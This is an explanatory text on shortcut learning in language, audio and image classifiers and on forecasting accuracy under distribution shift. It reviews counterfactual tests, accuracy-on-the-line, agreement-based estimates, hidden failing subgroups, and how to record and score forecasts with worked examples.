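The screen flagged all ten patterns for both models. But a higher error rate doesn't prove that the pattern causes the errors, since sentences with negation might be harder for some other reason.

### Changing one cue at a time

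To test for causation, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. They used the pattern's own code to confirm the removal and a second language model to check the label. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. They then measured how much the rewriting changed the classifier's probability for the suggested label. Five of the ten patterns illustrate the results. The odds ratio is the odds of the suggested label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

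| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change in probability | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "Is" or "there" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
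| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, so a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That pattern is weak evidence for the claim, because removing it changed the probability almost as much as removing negation words did. It also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. RoBERTa's results on three other contradiction patterns are better evidence, because removing those patterns changed its probabilities by less than three points, although BERT relied on all three.

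The researchers ran a control experiment on film reviews to check that the method doesn't mistake core cues for shortcuts. Words such as "superb" predict a positive review very well, but none of the 13 word patterns they could test counted as a shortcut. This makes sense, because a rewrite that keeps the review positive has to praise the film in other words, and a model that recognizes praise will give the same answer.

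Rewriting to remove a pattern also changes other things. When a pair contained several patterns, the researchers removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

Where editing is difficult, a tester can select cases instead. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained networks to recognize five kinds of sound. For each kind, they made one training set in which every clip of the target sound also contained a companion sound, such as laughter with applause, and another in which none did. They tested each network on target clips with and without the companion, keeping the clips of the other four kinds the same. The score averages the share of target clips the network recognizes and the share of other clips it correctly rejects.

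| Target and companion | Drop without companion, network trained with it | Same drop, network trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 points | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 points | −9.8 | 17.3 |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 points | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 points | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 points | −3.5 | 2.9 |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the first column of drops that the networks learned four of the five shortcuts. The exception was the dog network, which did no worse without the clock, although every dog in its training data was accompanied by one. But the clips with and without a companion are different recordings, so one set may be easier. The networks trained without the companion provide a check on this. They also did worse on the birds without wind, so about half of the 17.6-point drop may not come from a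 shortcut. All these differences are rough because each test set has only 50 target clips.

### Accuracy on the line

Tests like these need a list of suspected cues. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Accuracy on the Line* that ordinary test accuracy might often be enough to predict accuracy after a shift. They evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. They converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the normal-curve scale used earlier to predict how a trait spreads between topics.

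The points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. The line explained 99.6% of the variation when models trained on ImageNet were tested on new images that other researchers had collected in the same way, and 98.4% when models trained on satellite images were tested on images from later years. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

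Slides of breast tissue from different hospitals were an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Fitting the line that relates accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data requires correct labels for the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoided the need for these labels by measuring how often two networks give the same answer. They plotted this agreement on ordinary data against agreement on shifted data. Where accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

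For images with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network that is right on 90% of clear images has a converted accuracy of 1.28. The line gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88 for foggy images, which converts back to an accuracy of 81%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 80%. On datasets where agreement followed a line, the method's average error was at most two percentage points.

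The tissue slides were an exception here too. The agreement line explained only 23% of the variation, so a forecaster would at least have had reason not to trust it. Baek and colleagues also found that the two lines match only when the classifiers are neural networks.

### When the line bends or reverses

A straight-line relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy does not show that models avoid shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests leave the important shortcuts intact. If a shift broke a shortcut the models relied on, higher ordinary accuracy should no longer reliably come with higher shifted accuracy. Most of the leading tests still show the line, so a good result on them is weak evidence about whether a model relies on shortcuts.

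When there is a strong shortcut, the line can bend. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracy on different subgroups and found that the points formed a moon shape. It also found that the agreement points then lie above the accuracy points, so a forecast based on agreement would be too optimistic. This is expected, because two networks that follow the same shortcut agree on the same wrong answers.

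Other methods that use unlabelled data have similar trouble. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods, including agreement, on 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. They also failed on subgroups affected by strong shortcuts.

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. When they added many wrong labels and let the networks fit all of them, networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The relation stayed positive when the labels were correct, and was weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit every wrong label.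 In these experiments, the reversal required both a shortcut and memorized wrong labels.

Their explanation is that a network memorizes a wrong label by using incidental details of the image. Each detail may have little influence, but a shift can move many of them in a harmful direction at once. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier gives equally large weights to n irrelevant features, that a shift moves each one independently by an average of half a standard deviation in the harmful direction, and that the original decision was close. Their bound on the chance of an error then simplifies to

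chance of error ≥ 1 − e^(−n/8)

This is 63% for eight features and over 99% for 40. More data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate has more wrong labels to memorize. In their simulations with wrong labels, more data raised ordinary accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

### Averages that hide failing subgroups

The line can also hold for average accuracy but fail for most cases. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on two fifths of the shifted cases but lowers it from 70% to 65% on the other three fifths. Average accuracy still rises from 66% to 71%.

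In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted cases each model got right. They then used an optimization program to select cases on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset whose correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was −0.3 or lower.

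| Shifted data | Share of cases in the subset |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 47% |
| Tissue slides from two other hospitals | 41% and 27% |
| Photographs of objects from another collection | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 25% |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the cases and −0.60 within the subset. The correlation was close to zero among the cases that models most often got wrong, so the subset was not simply the hardest cases. The subsets also showed negative correlations on models that the program had not used to select them, including models with different architectures, though the correlations were weaker for those.

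Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selections on new models but not on new cases. The selection also doesn't identify the shortcut. Hospital records showed that some conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the X-ray subset, but most datasets have no such records. The researchers also had language and vision models describe what distinguished the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable.

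### Test sets with the same shortcuts

A dataset from a different source can contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so it may be a poor test of whether a model relies on them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models that answer questions by finding the answer in a passage. The models were trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions. Earlier research had identified several shortcuts they use, such as choosing an answer that appears in the passage near words from the question.

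For each of five shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it doesn't. A model's reliance on a shortcut is its relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. The researchers ranked the models by average reliance and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the models' rankings on SQuAD and five other datasets. This statistic is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

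The researchers also trained a model on each dataset and measured how heavily it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the reliance ranking (τ) | Average reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper also gives slightly lower values of τ for the first two, 0.81 and 0.76.)

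Ranking models by their performance on NaturalQuestions put only about 55% of model pairs in the right order (τ = 0.09). Ranking them by their performance on ordinary SQuAD questions put 85% in the right order, even though those questions come from the training distribution. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more on average than the most robust model.

Models learned at least some of SQuAD's shortcuts from every dataset. If a test set shares a shortcut with the training data, a model that uses the shortcut may score better on the test. The table also shows that a dataset's value for training is a poor guide to its value for testing. TriviaQA was the best test of reliance on shortcuts, but a model trained on it relied on them almost five times as much as the SQuAD model. Štefánik and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They compared a fairly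 small set of models on one task, so the exact order of the datasets may not hold for other models or tasks.

### Recording a forecast before the test

The forecaster should write down which cases will fail and by how much before looking at any results. Otherwise it is easy to find some failing group afterwards and treat it as confirmation. For Waterbirds, the record could look like this, with invented numbers:

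| Group | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 96% |
| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 58% |
| Landbirds on land | 98% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 88% |

If the groups are equally large, the forecast average is 84.5% and the measured average is 85.25%. These averages are close because the forecast's errors on the two groups that mattered, 7 and 8 points, cancelled out. The forecast was still useful, since expecting the ordinary accuracy of 97% to hold everywhere would have led to errors of 39 and 9 points on the same groups.

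A small trial model can supply the first estimates. The forecaster should also plan how many cases each group needs. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with 100 images and 1.9 points with 642 images, the size of the worst group in the Waterbirds test set.

The test data should break the suspected link and change as little else as possible. This matters most when the proxy and the core cue agreed so closely in training that ordinary tests could not distinguish them. A single test set may have a larger or smaller shift than deployment, so it is better to build several with different degrees of shift.

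*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for text from two sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals. It measures the link between label and source as the logarithm of the ratio of the label's frequencies in the two sources. If 60% of the training notes from one hospital mention drug abuse and 20% of those from the other do, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.1. Test sets with ratios of 3, 1 and 1/3 then represent shifts of 0, 1.1 and 2.2. In its experiments, worst-group accuracy followed the size of the shift almost linearly but did not follow ordinary accuracy. A forecaster can therefore predict accuracy at several shifts and check whether the model deteriorates at the expected rate.

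### When a passed test misleads

A model can pass even a well-chosen test by luck if the test has very few cases from the important group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes validation data with only two minority cases. A model that gets such cases right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 independent versions, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will get both right, and the developer may choose it for that reason. In the study's experiments, accuracy averaged over groups was consistently higher on the validation data used to choose the models than on the final test data. On one dataset, relying on this validation accuracy also led to the wrong choice of settings.

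The validation data may have the same weakness as the training data. When Verma retrained the DistilBERT fake-news classifier with five random seeds, its average F1 was 0.9999 on validation data but 0.26 on articles about new topics. Much of this fall came from the cut-off above which the classifier labels an article fake. With the best cut-off for the new topics, F1 would have been 0.80. The classifier still scored a fake article higher than a genuine one about 95% of the time. A forecast of "little change" would be roughly right for the ranking but badly wrong for F1, so the record has to name the measure and say how the tester will set the cut-off.

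A pass also applies only to the cues the test changed. A network that no longer fails on mismatched backgrounds may still rely on the photograph's compression settings, and a test that doesn't change those settings can't detect this.

### Scoring the forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast of the size of a drop is to compare its absolute error with the error of predicting no drop. To forecast whether a model will use a particular cue, the forecaster can give a probability and score it by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the model uses the cue and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the model uses the cue and 0.64 if it does not.

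The ten sentence patterns show why forecasters should avoid certainty. BERT and RoBERTa together give 20 outcomes, and in 15 of them the model used the pattern. A forecaster who was certain that both models would use every pattern would have an average score of 0.25, the same as one who said 50% each time. Saying 75% each time would have scored 0.19. The 75% rate is known only in hindsight, but the next forecaster can treat 0.19 as the score to beat by predicting which patterns each model ignores.
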